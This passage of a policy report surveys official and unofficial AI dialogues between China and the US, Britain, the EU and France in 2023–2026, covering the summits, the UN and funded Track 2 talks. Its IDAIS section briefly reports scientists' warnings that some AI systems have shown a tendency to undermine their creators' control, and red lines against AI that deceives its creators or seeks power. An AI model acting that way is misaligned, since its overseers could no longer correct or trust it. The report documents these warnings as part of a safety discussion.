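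Between the two meetings, the Treasury replaced the National Security Council and the State Department as the leading body on the American side. In China, responsibility appears to have moved from the foreign ministry, which held it in 2024, to the officials in charge of trade. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not say which one that was, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

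The restart therefore did not visibly build on Geneva. Nobody presented New York as the second session the two governments had agreed to hold, and the officials known to have attended were economic negotiators. A Treasury secretary who sees his Chinese counterpart several times a year can easily put AI on the agenda. But a dialogue attached to trade talks has to compete with tariffs for time and may suffer if the trade talks fail.

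### Washington, late September 2026

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results of the visit late on the night of the 25th, and the Chinese State Council published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both texts, which match almost word for word. Both governments said they had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. No earlier step in the official record has accounts that match this closely.

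The texts differ in two places. The American text calls the new body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and refers to a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's first report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), used it. Either the Americans overstated what Xi had accepted, or Beijing understood that each side could use its own term.

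The two versions also differ on the date. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026", so the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October. In both versions, the exchange is the "next" one, which implies that the New York talks counted as the first.

Both texts left out important details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on this, according to ABC News. This work is separate from the channel, although an accident involving military AI could fall under both.

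#### What each government thought it had agreed to

Officials on both sides soon explained how they understood the dialogue, and their explanations differed more than the texts did. Kratsios wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", and that Washington had asked the G20 countries not to govern AI either. Kratsios had taken the same position at the Security Council a year earlier, before the new dialogue.

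According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a report in Japanese, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said on 28 September that China wanted a fair global system for governing AI, with the UN in the central role. He then said that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States, through the official dialogue and in other ways. Beijing thus presented the dialogue with Washington as part of a global effort that the Americans had just rejected.

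The presidents also differed. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control, according to The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a later Straits Times article.

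The two governments reached an agreement despite these differences because an exchange of views and a channel for warnings require neither country to change its policy. The differences would matter much more if the dialogue moved on to common rules. Yuyuan Tantian's article shows that at least some people in China expected this to happen. The tasks it listed for November included a shared definition of "major risk" and consequences for a government that failed to report an incident.

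### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen summit

On 6 November, Bessent and Greer held a video call with He Lifeng. China "expressed serious concern" about new American restrictions on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention AI, even though the same officials had discussed it in New York and their next session was planned for that month.

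Four days later Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that, besides avoiding misunderstandings, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to The Straits Times, he also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

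Bessent's speech went well beyond his remarks in May, which were mainly about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Testing before release concerns what the two countries' own developers do, which is much closer to what Chinese experts had been asking for. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and China did not publish a matching agenda.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department again tightened its export controls on chips. Trade officials had made more progress by then. They had held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade, which deals with tariff cuts, by video on 13 November.

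Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also had to cover trade, Taiwan and fentanyl, so the exchange on AI was probably short.

China published its readout through Xinhua the same day. According to the version in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words, and used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. The readout does not mention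 the dialogue or the incident channel.

#### The reported agreement on military AI

The following day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed at the summit that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it. His remarks come from the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried.

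If both governments confirmed this commitment, it would be the broadest in the official record, since the Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in two ways. The words "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of a single target. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human. Under this narrower version, a commander could approve an attack and then leave autonomous weapons to carry it out. The main question in the debate over military AI is whether a human must approve each target or only the attack as a whole.

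The Chinese readout does not confirm either version. It presents Xi's sentence on human control as his own opinion, and that sentence concerns AI in general, with no reference to armed forces. Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship, but the readout contains no similar statement of agreement about military AI.

Trump may have responded to Xi's general remark in a way that Bessent took for an agreement about armed forces. Or the presidents may have reached a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, perhaps because its military had not approved any wording. Bessent may also have exaggerated, since he had reason to show results from a trip whose trade talks produced no specific announcements. Until China confirms the agreement or one of the governments publishes its wording, it is best treated as an American claim about a conversation.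 The Lima statement covers far less but is a much firmer basis for later talks.

### Did the AI dialogue meet in November?

There is no public record of a separate working session on AI in November, so there is no known list of participants and no published text.

On 17 November, two days before the summit, the session had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that day that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, five days after the presidents met, the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the dialogue should discuss next. A photo caption in the essay still described the next session as set for November and did not indicate that it had taken place.

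The two governments could have met without announcing it, but that would be unusual. Both published readouts after Geneva, and Xinhua reported the New York talks within a day. China's commerce ministry announced the date of the Board of Trade's 13 November video meeting within a week, though that meeting was far less prominent. A session on AI in the last days of November might have taken as long to be reported, but by early December there had been time for at least a short notice.

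Another possibility is that Washington regards the Shenzhen summit as the promised session. The White House had spoken of an "exchange" rather than a meeting between officials, and Bessent said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue. If Washington does see it that way, the governments kept to their timetable. But the Chinese negotiator who told Yuyuan Tantian that specific issues would have to wait until November had more in mind than a few minutes of talk between presidents.

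The simplest explanation is that the session was delayed, as the talks planned for early summer had been. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027.

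## How do Britain, France, the EU and other Western governments talk with China about AI?

Britain, France and the European Union each have their own official contacts with China on AI. The EU's are the oldest. Its commissioners first discussed AI with a Chinese vice premier in September 2020, more than three years before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. But all three rarely meet Chinese officials about AI, and only Britain has a regular channel that deals with AI alone.

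| Channel | Began | Level | Known meetings | Stated subjects | Latest known session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue | September 2020 | Commission vice-president and Chinese vice premier | 2 | Digital rules, AI, technical standards, data, product safety | 18 September 2023 |
| France–China joint statement | 6 May 2024 | Presidents | No separate session on AI known | AI and global governance | – |
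| UK–China AI dialogue | 20 May 2025 | Directors in the two foreign ministries | 1, perhaps 2 | National AI policies, global governance, help for developing countries | 20 May 2025, perhaps 20 May 2026 |

### The EU's digital dialogue

The EU and China held their first High-level Digital Dialogue online to prepare for a videoconference between their leaders. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission and Vice Premier Liu He discussed AI, technical standards, product safety, digital taxes and research, according to the Commission's notice of the meeting, *EU-China*.

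The second session took place three years after the first. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the restart while visiting Beijing in April 2023, and Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová met Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing there that September. The two sides also agreed to resume a more technical dialogue on information technology, which began in 2009 and had not been held since 2020. These details come from the European Commission's *EU-China* notice of the session.

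On AI, the Commission presented its draft AI Act and stressed respect for human rights. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), Jourová told reporters that she had raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. She also spoke of "extreme risks" from AI and said that China had to take part in designing multilateral governance. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023) led with Zhang's promise to open China's digital sector further and listed AI among several topics.

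The meeting's most practical result was a plan, signed by the Commission and China's customs administration, to exchange information rapidly on unsafe products sold online, hold regular workshops and train companies in EU safety rules. The two sides agreed nothing comparable on AI. One likely reason is that product safety already had laws and agencies to enforce them, while the AI Act was still a proposal.

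There is no sign of a third session. The China entry on the European Commission's *Asia Pacific* page ends with the September 2023 session, though the page may be out of date. The EU has continued its digital meetings with friendlier countries. A June 2026 stocktake by the Council of the EU describes talks with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada that included research on AI and its governance.

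Less powerful EU bodies have continued to discuss AI with China. Members of the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee talked about responsible AI governance on a visit there, according to *European Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee delegation concludes mission to China*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). In September 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, held its 21st round table with its Chinese counterpart in Hangzhou. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026), a report on a Chinese state website, says both sides called for more cooperation on AI governance. Miao Wei, from China's national political advisory body, wanted countries to work together against cross-border crime involving AI. Much of the discussion was about jobs. The European committee only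 advises the EU's institutions, so it could not commit them to anything.

### France: a statement and some visits

The joint statement of May 2024 carries more authority than a meeting of officials because it came out of a state visit. *The State of AI Safety in China* treated it as one of several signs that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. However, presidents can promise deeper discussions without assigning anyone to hold them.

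The public contacts between France and China that followed were mostly at each other's conferences. China backed the text of the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, and that July Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy, spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. France thus has access to senior people in Beijing, but the two governments have no known series of working meetings where they could return to a problem over time.

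### Britain's dialogue with the arms control department

Britain's channel looks more like a working dialogue. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office, chaired the first session in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Four Chinese agencies took part, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, and the British side included the technology department and the Cabinet Office. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all the participating agencies but describes the discussion in only one paragraph. The two sides agreed to stay in touch about global governance, carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and help developing countries build their AI capabilities.

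When Concordia AI wrote about the meeting soon afterwards, Britain had not published its own readout. Concordia AI thought the dangers of frontier AI might have come up, because British governments had often raised them, but could not confirm it. Days earlier, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had called for international cooperation on testing AI for risks and complained that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far.

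The agreed subjects were much more general than some experts had wanted. In October 2024, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had drawn on proposals from an international group of scientists and urged Britain and China to consider agreements on AI emergencies, including a way to convene the countries' AI safety authorities and a minimum set of preparations. The Chinese readout mentions no such measures, which the commentary had argued were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal what British and other Western developers could do.

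Prime Minister Keir Starmer's visit to Beijing in January 2026 gave the dialogue a chance to continue. Zhang (2026) reports in *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* that the two governments agreed to hold a new round of their institutional dialogues within the year. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Xi had urged wider cooperation in several fields, including AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as summarised by MLex (2026), the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said in June that Britain would deepen cooperation on subjects including AI through regular dialogue.

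It is unclear whether the AI dialogue has met a second time. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a session in Beijing on 20 May 2026. The chairs, agencies and day of the year match the 2025 meeting, so MLex may have put the wrong year on an old statement. But MLex says the meeting was on a Wednesday, which fits 2026 and not 2025, and it gives Jones a different job title. A second session would also fit what the two governments agreed in January. Without a dated notice from either government, it is safest to count one session and treat the second as possible.

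British ministers do not publicise their dialogue with China on AI. In a House of Lords debate on 23 June 2026, a minister said Britain worked with others on AI through the summits, the G7, the UN and partnerships between national AI security institutes, but she did not mention the dialogue with China, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a peer remarked that any international agreement would depend on China and the United States, and asked about Britain's own AI capabilities, the minister answered only the question about Britain.

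Another British channel may matter more in a crisis. Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (January 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that British and Chinese security officials had created a Cyber Dialogue to discuss hacking and deterrence in private and to stop incidents from escalating. Attacks carried out with AI would be an obvious subject for it, although it is not an AI dialogue.

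### Who signed what at the AI summits

Western governments also meet China at international AI summits. The series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, along with the United States, Britain and the EU, signed a declaration calling for "an inclusive global dialogue" and more research on frontier AI safety.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies, including some Chinese developers, made safety commitments. More than a year later, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

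Western governments split at the Paris summit in February 2025. China, France and India were among 58 countries that, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, signed a statement calling for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the United States warned against "excessive regulation", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

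China also used the Paris summit to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading research institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an official of China's economic planning commission confirmed in July 2025 that the founders had government support. Foreign institutes now have a Chinese organization to contact, though it lacks the powers of a government agency.

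India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, where Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen represented the EU. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao (2026) complains that the Paris and India summits turned from safety to development, innovation and investment. Yao blames Western countries and notes that both Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The criticism is partly fair, but China has pushed in the same direction, since its AI diplomacy is largely about helping developing countries acquire the technology.

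China and Western governments still contribute experts to a scientific report that grew out of the summits, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2026). China, France, Germany, Canada, Australia and the EU are among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated experts to its advisory panel. The experts gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

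### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. China was among the more than 120 countries that co-sponsored the US resolution, which was adopted in March. Most of it concerns development, but one section covers the testing of AI systems, reports of misuse by third parties and the exchange of information about risks. China's resolution, adopted in July with 143 co-sponsors, deals with building AI capacity in developing countries. No country voted against either resolution, partly because neither is binding.

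China followed up that September, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a ten-point action plan at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia. He rejected "using a single set of values as the sole standard for AI governance", according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, a record of China's international activities on AI. In December China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to promote the plan, and more than 80 countries sent representatives.

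The UN has since created two permanent bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses the evidence on AI for all governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that more than 170 countries attended. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states. In his speech, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

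On the choice of forum, the EU is thus closer to Beijing than to Washington, which rejects global governance of AI. In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for a central UN role when asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026). But Europeans who share China's preference of forum may still want different rules. Jourová went to Beijing to talk about universal human rights, and Wang's objection to a single set of values was aimed at such arguments.

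### China's own conference and organisation

China also convenes governments itself, mainly at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which is part trade fair and part diplomatic event. WAIC began in Shanghai in 2018, and China added a ministerial meeting in 2024. More than 30 countries and international organisations attended the second ministerial meeting in July 2025. Concordia AI noted that it produced no immediate results and seemed to focus on developing countries.

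The 2025 conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Several of its proposals would be familiar to Western safety institutes, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise and a global framework for exchanging information on threats. Concordia AI doubted how much the proposals would achieve, because the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not say which Chinese agency would carry it out.

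*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi attended the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in person for the first time in July 2026. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Sun Xiaobo, who had chaired the talks with Britain, was by then the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs and presented the event to the press. Beijing evidently sees its dialogue with London as part of a worldwide diplomatic effort, whereas it had assigned the Geneva talks with the Americans to its North America department.

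The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body only a year earlier. According to Lingua Sinica's list, 12 of the founders are in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe (Russia, Belarus and Serbia). No major Western economy joined, and neither did India. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which helps China present WAICO as a supplement to the UN.

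Yao describes WAICO as a platform for the Global South, and its membership so far fits that description. The risk for Western governments is that China will gradually do more of its work on AI governance in forums where they are not represented. For example, if WAICO began to set standards for testing, its members might adopt them before Europeans had seen a draft. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, since the members have agreed on a "people-centered approach" but have published little about what the organisation will do.

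Canada and Australia, like the United States, also meet China in APEC, which China chaired in 2026. Officials held a policy dialogue on AI and the digital economy in Dalian that August. After the 2025 summit, *AI Safety in China* observed that APEC's discussions had so far been more about developing AI than about its safety.

### Contact without Washington

One argument for these exchanges is that they keep China and the West in contact when Washington and Beijing are not talking. Concordia AI suggested this in 2025, writing that the British dialogue might prove an important "window" while the American one was stalled. The dates partly support the argument. Between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York talks of September 2026, Chinese officials held at least one session on AI with Britain, joined France and the EU in backing the Paris text, and attended the first Global Dialogue.

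The EU's record is weaker. Its digital dialogue, the oldest of these channels, has no known session in those 28 months, when the American channel was also inactive. The EU dialogue had already lapsed once, from 2020 to 2023. European governments have their own disputes with China over issues such as trade and human rights, so their talks can stop for reasons unrelated to the United States.

It is also doubtful how far talks with Britain can substitute for talks with the United States. There is no public evidence that Britain passed on anything it learned in Beijing, or that its dialogue helped restart the American one. The presidents and their trade negotiators restarted the American dialogue, while an arms control official handled the British talks. The British dialogue may still have been useful to Britain, which has its own reasons to know how China regulates AI.

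Sceptics say that such channels achieve little without the United States. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and the US government controls the sale of the chips that China wants most. Britain and the EU cannot bargain with either. The only commitment on nuclear weapons and the only agreed channel for AI incidents are both between the United States and China, which supports the sceptics' view. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the Chinese government, has complained more broadly that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

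American participation does not guarantee results either. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and initiated the first UN resolution on AI, but neither is binding. The European channels have hardly been tested. The EU's dialogue has met twice in six years and Britain's once or twice, and each meeting had a long agenda.

Europeans can reach practical agreements with China without the United States when they have something of their own to offer. The EU was able to agree a plan with Chinese customs on unsafe products because Chinese sellers want access to the European market and the EU decides what may be sold there. Similar agreements could cover AI products that Chinese companies sell in Europe. An agreement on the risks of the most advanced models would be much harder to reach, because any limits China accepted would also have to bind its American competitors.

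## What do the unofficial dialogues do, and is there evidence that they matter?

By late 2026 the official channels between China and the West had produced only a handful of working meetings on AI, while Brookings and CISS alone had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks. Unofficial talks clearly give people more time to discuss AI. It is harder to establish whether they change what governments do, partly because most of the information about them comes from people who organise, fund or attend them.

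### How a series works

A series usually begins when two institutions, one from each side, agree on a subject and each assemble a team. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explains the process from a funder's point of view. The charity has supported several of these dialogues and interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers. It looks above all for "convening power", the ability to attract people officials will listen to. Senior people on one side tend to attract senior people on the other.

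A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including hotel and conference rooms for a week and briefings before and after. Founders Pledge warns against saving money on comfort. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly over dinner or drinks, so the informal conversations may matter more. Founders Pledge also defends business-class flights because they help attract influential people. Participants benefit personally from this advice, but nearly everyone Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the value of meeting in person.

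Participants and governments also care who funds the dialogues. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to look for non-partisan funders. Founders Pledge prefers funders from neutral countries, because officials may otherwise mistake a dialogue for a foreign influence operation.

Whom organisers should invite depends on what they hope to achieve. Guest and colleagues mainly suggest inviting technical experts to discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, along with people from third countries so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two rivals. Founders Pledge puts more weight on former officials and personal friends of decision-makers. Technical experts can work out what a safety measure would require, but former officials are more likely to know who in the government should hear about it.

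The organisers then set rules on confidentiality. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Organisers can also keep some or all participants' names secret. Guest and colleagues suggest announcing only some names, which protects people who might get into trouble at home and still gives the talks some credibility.

The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 used role-play to get beyond general principles, which the Chinese participants had at first preferred to discuss, according to the former senior American official who spoke to DefenseScoop. In one scenario, a weapon belonging to one invented country hit a plane and killed a pilot from another. The weapon's owners said the algorithm had made a mistake and nobody had intended the attack. The participants realised that rivals as tense as China and the United States would not believe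 this unless the owners had done enough testing beforehand to prove it.

Around 2020 the group was working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It later moved on to guidelines for testing military AI, which were to include standards for investigating accidents and for keeping a weapon out of service until its owners had fixed the fault. The discussions could be rough. When a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level" and the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

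Some dialogue series end each round with a public text. Guest and colleagues think a joint text is particularly useful when experts in both countries are worried about AI but neither group knows that the other is. Each country may then hold back from safety measures because it expects the other to do nothing. A joint text can correct that belief, provided influential people read it.

After a dialogue, the participants brief their governments. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect this. Teams may first discuss among themselves which of the other side's claims to believe. Officials sometimes ask a participant to raise an idea, to learn whether the other government is interested without proposing it themselves. American organisers have a legal reason to stress that they do not speak for their government. The Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign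 governments a crime.

### Brookings and Tsinghua: ideas that governments can disown

The Brookings–CISS talks are about national security and mainly aim to keep AI from drawing the United States and China into a conflict that neither wants. Two of the American participants, former US officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, described the talks on Brookings' podcast from Geneva in July 2026. Edelman had just appeared with Xiao Qian of CISS at a United Nations conference on AI and security.

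Edelman said the talks explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He compared them to a UN expert group on cybersecurity in which he had taken part. The experts tried to anticipate where policy was going and reach common understandings, and governments could then use some of the work or none of it. He said officials have no time to hold a hundred hours of talks or write a fifty-page study on every question.

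The biggest obstacle has been the state of relations between the two countries, which can worsen for reasons unrelated to AI. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly became more productive. If he is right, one or two sessions are too few to judge a series of talks, official or unofficial.

Participants in the talks have produced glossaries and found some shared concerns. Edelman said that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also found it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up. Americans had been saying this about their own government for years. These are one side's impressions, but participants are well placed to judge what they learned about each other.

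### The scientists' dialogues: demands in public

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work in almost the opposite way. Most participants are well-known scientists, and they publish a statement under their own names after each meeting. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first meeting in 2023. According to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and accepts no money from corporate AI labs. Fynn Heide, one of the forum's founders, also co-wrote the advice by Guest and colleagues, which came out on 31 October 2023, the date the website gives for the first meeting.

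| Meeting | Date | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Agreements and institutions for emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; research on verifying safety claims |
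| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring; red lines that can be verified worldwide; AI that is safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Joint efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks and misuse of biology |

The demands became more specific after the first meeting. In Beijing the scientists named things that developers should never build, and in Venice they looked for ways to enforce those limits, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One idea, found in the version of the statement that Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, was to make market access depend on a country's compliance with global standards. The scientists also wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines set in Beijing.

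In the Shanghai statement, which was about deception, the signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and gave examples. In London the scientists turned to misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill and no state backing might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that are now possible only for governments, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

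IDAIS has good access to Chinese officials. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and chief executives, and the organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". They held similar meetings in Shanghai in 2025. Concordia AI reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who took part in the Shanghai dialogue, had discussed AI safety in private meetings in China. However, the organisers do not say which officials came, and officials can express enthusiasm to famous guests without committing to anything. As far as the public record shows, neither China nor the United States has since adopted the Beijing red lines.

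Companies are less well represented, especially American ones. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement. On the organisers' list of signatories, which mainly covers the first three statements, the only person listed as working for a leading American developer is Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. Even a chief executive's signature does not commit the company to anything.

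### The digital economy dialogue: a list for officials

The digital economy talks between the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, are more commercial. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the eight-member American delegation to Beijing in October 2025. It included people from private equity, insurance, consulting and a technology trade association, but no one listed as affiliated with a leading AI developer. The Chinese side included the head of the China Semiconductor Industry Association's secretariat and Xiao Qian, who takes part in at least two of these dialogue series.

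In the text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the delegates recommended that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted the two governments to start talks on AI safety and security, focusing on compatible methods of testing AI, which they thought more realistic in the near term than identical standards. They also asked for a high-level dialogue among leading labs and safety experts on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in relations between the two governments.

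Other recommendations, on cooperation in general, are that the two countries should support the international AI summits, promote red lines at the United Nations, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks. The recommendations also include joint research on AI for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology, and talks on copyright and high-quality data for training models.

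The delegates called Track 2 talks "indispensable" and often the only working venue for discussing some of these issues. They asked governments to link these talks formally to official ones in 2026, and proposed a separate series on the commercial use of AI. People who take part in a dialogue are likely to recommend more of it, but the delegates were largely right about the lack of official talks. By October 2025, the American and Chinese governments had held no formal talks on AI for 17 months.

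### Other series and known grants

Founders Pledge has published the size of several grants it made or advised on. One went to a dialogue about nuclear weapons rather than AI, but it gives an idea of the sums involved.

| Dialogue | Organisers | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| US–China, on AI | Brookings | $100,000 |
| US–China | Carnegie China | $100,000 |
| US–China, one session on AI and biological risks | INHR and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association | €115,000 |
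| US–China, on nuclear risks | Pacific Forum and CFISS, a Chinese foundation | $200,000 |

At the prices Founders Pledge gives, each grant would pay for at most two sessions and perhaps only part of one. These grants come from a single funder, and total spending on unofficial talks about AI is unknown. Founders Pledge also recommends giving to FAR.AI, a research organisation that has acted as an umbrella for IDAIS.

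The Thailand meeting was probably part of INHR's series. Founders Pledge writes that it funded the talks on AI and biology in which DefenseScoop's unnamed official took part, and the only such talks on its list are those of INHR and CACDA.

Some other events are closely related to these dialogues. Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. On 30 April 2026, American and Chinese scholars spoke about existential risks from AI at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the speakers included Xue Lan and the physicist Max Tegmark, who have both signed IDAIS statements. The meeting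 was one way for participants in unofficial talks to reach legislators, who take no part in official talks.

### How the talks are supposed to influence governments

Founders Pledge describes several specific ways that conversations between private citizens could change what a state does. Supporters often say that dialogue "builds trust" or "finds common ground", but Founders Pledge complains that people who use these phrases rarely explain how dialogue would have that effect.

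One use of unofficial dialogues is that participants can do work for which diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge. The best-known precedent comes from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met unofficially. Around 1960, the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to tell a secret nuclear test from an earthquake, because the Soviet side objected to inspectors. Pugwash participants proposed using sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. Governments never used the boxes, but two senior American officials credited the idea with helping to revive the negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

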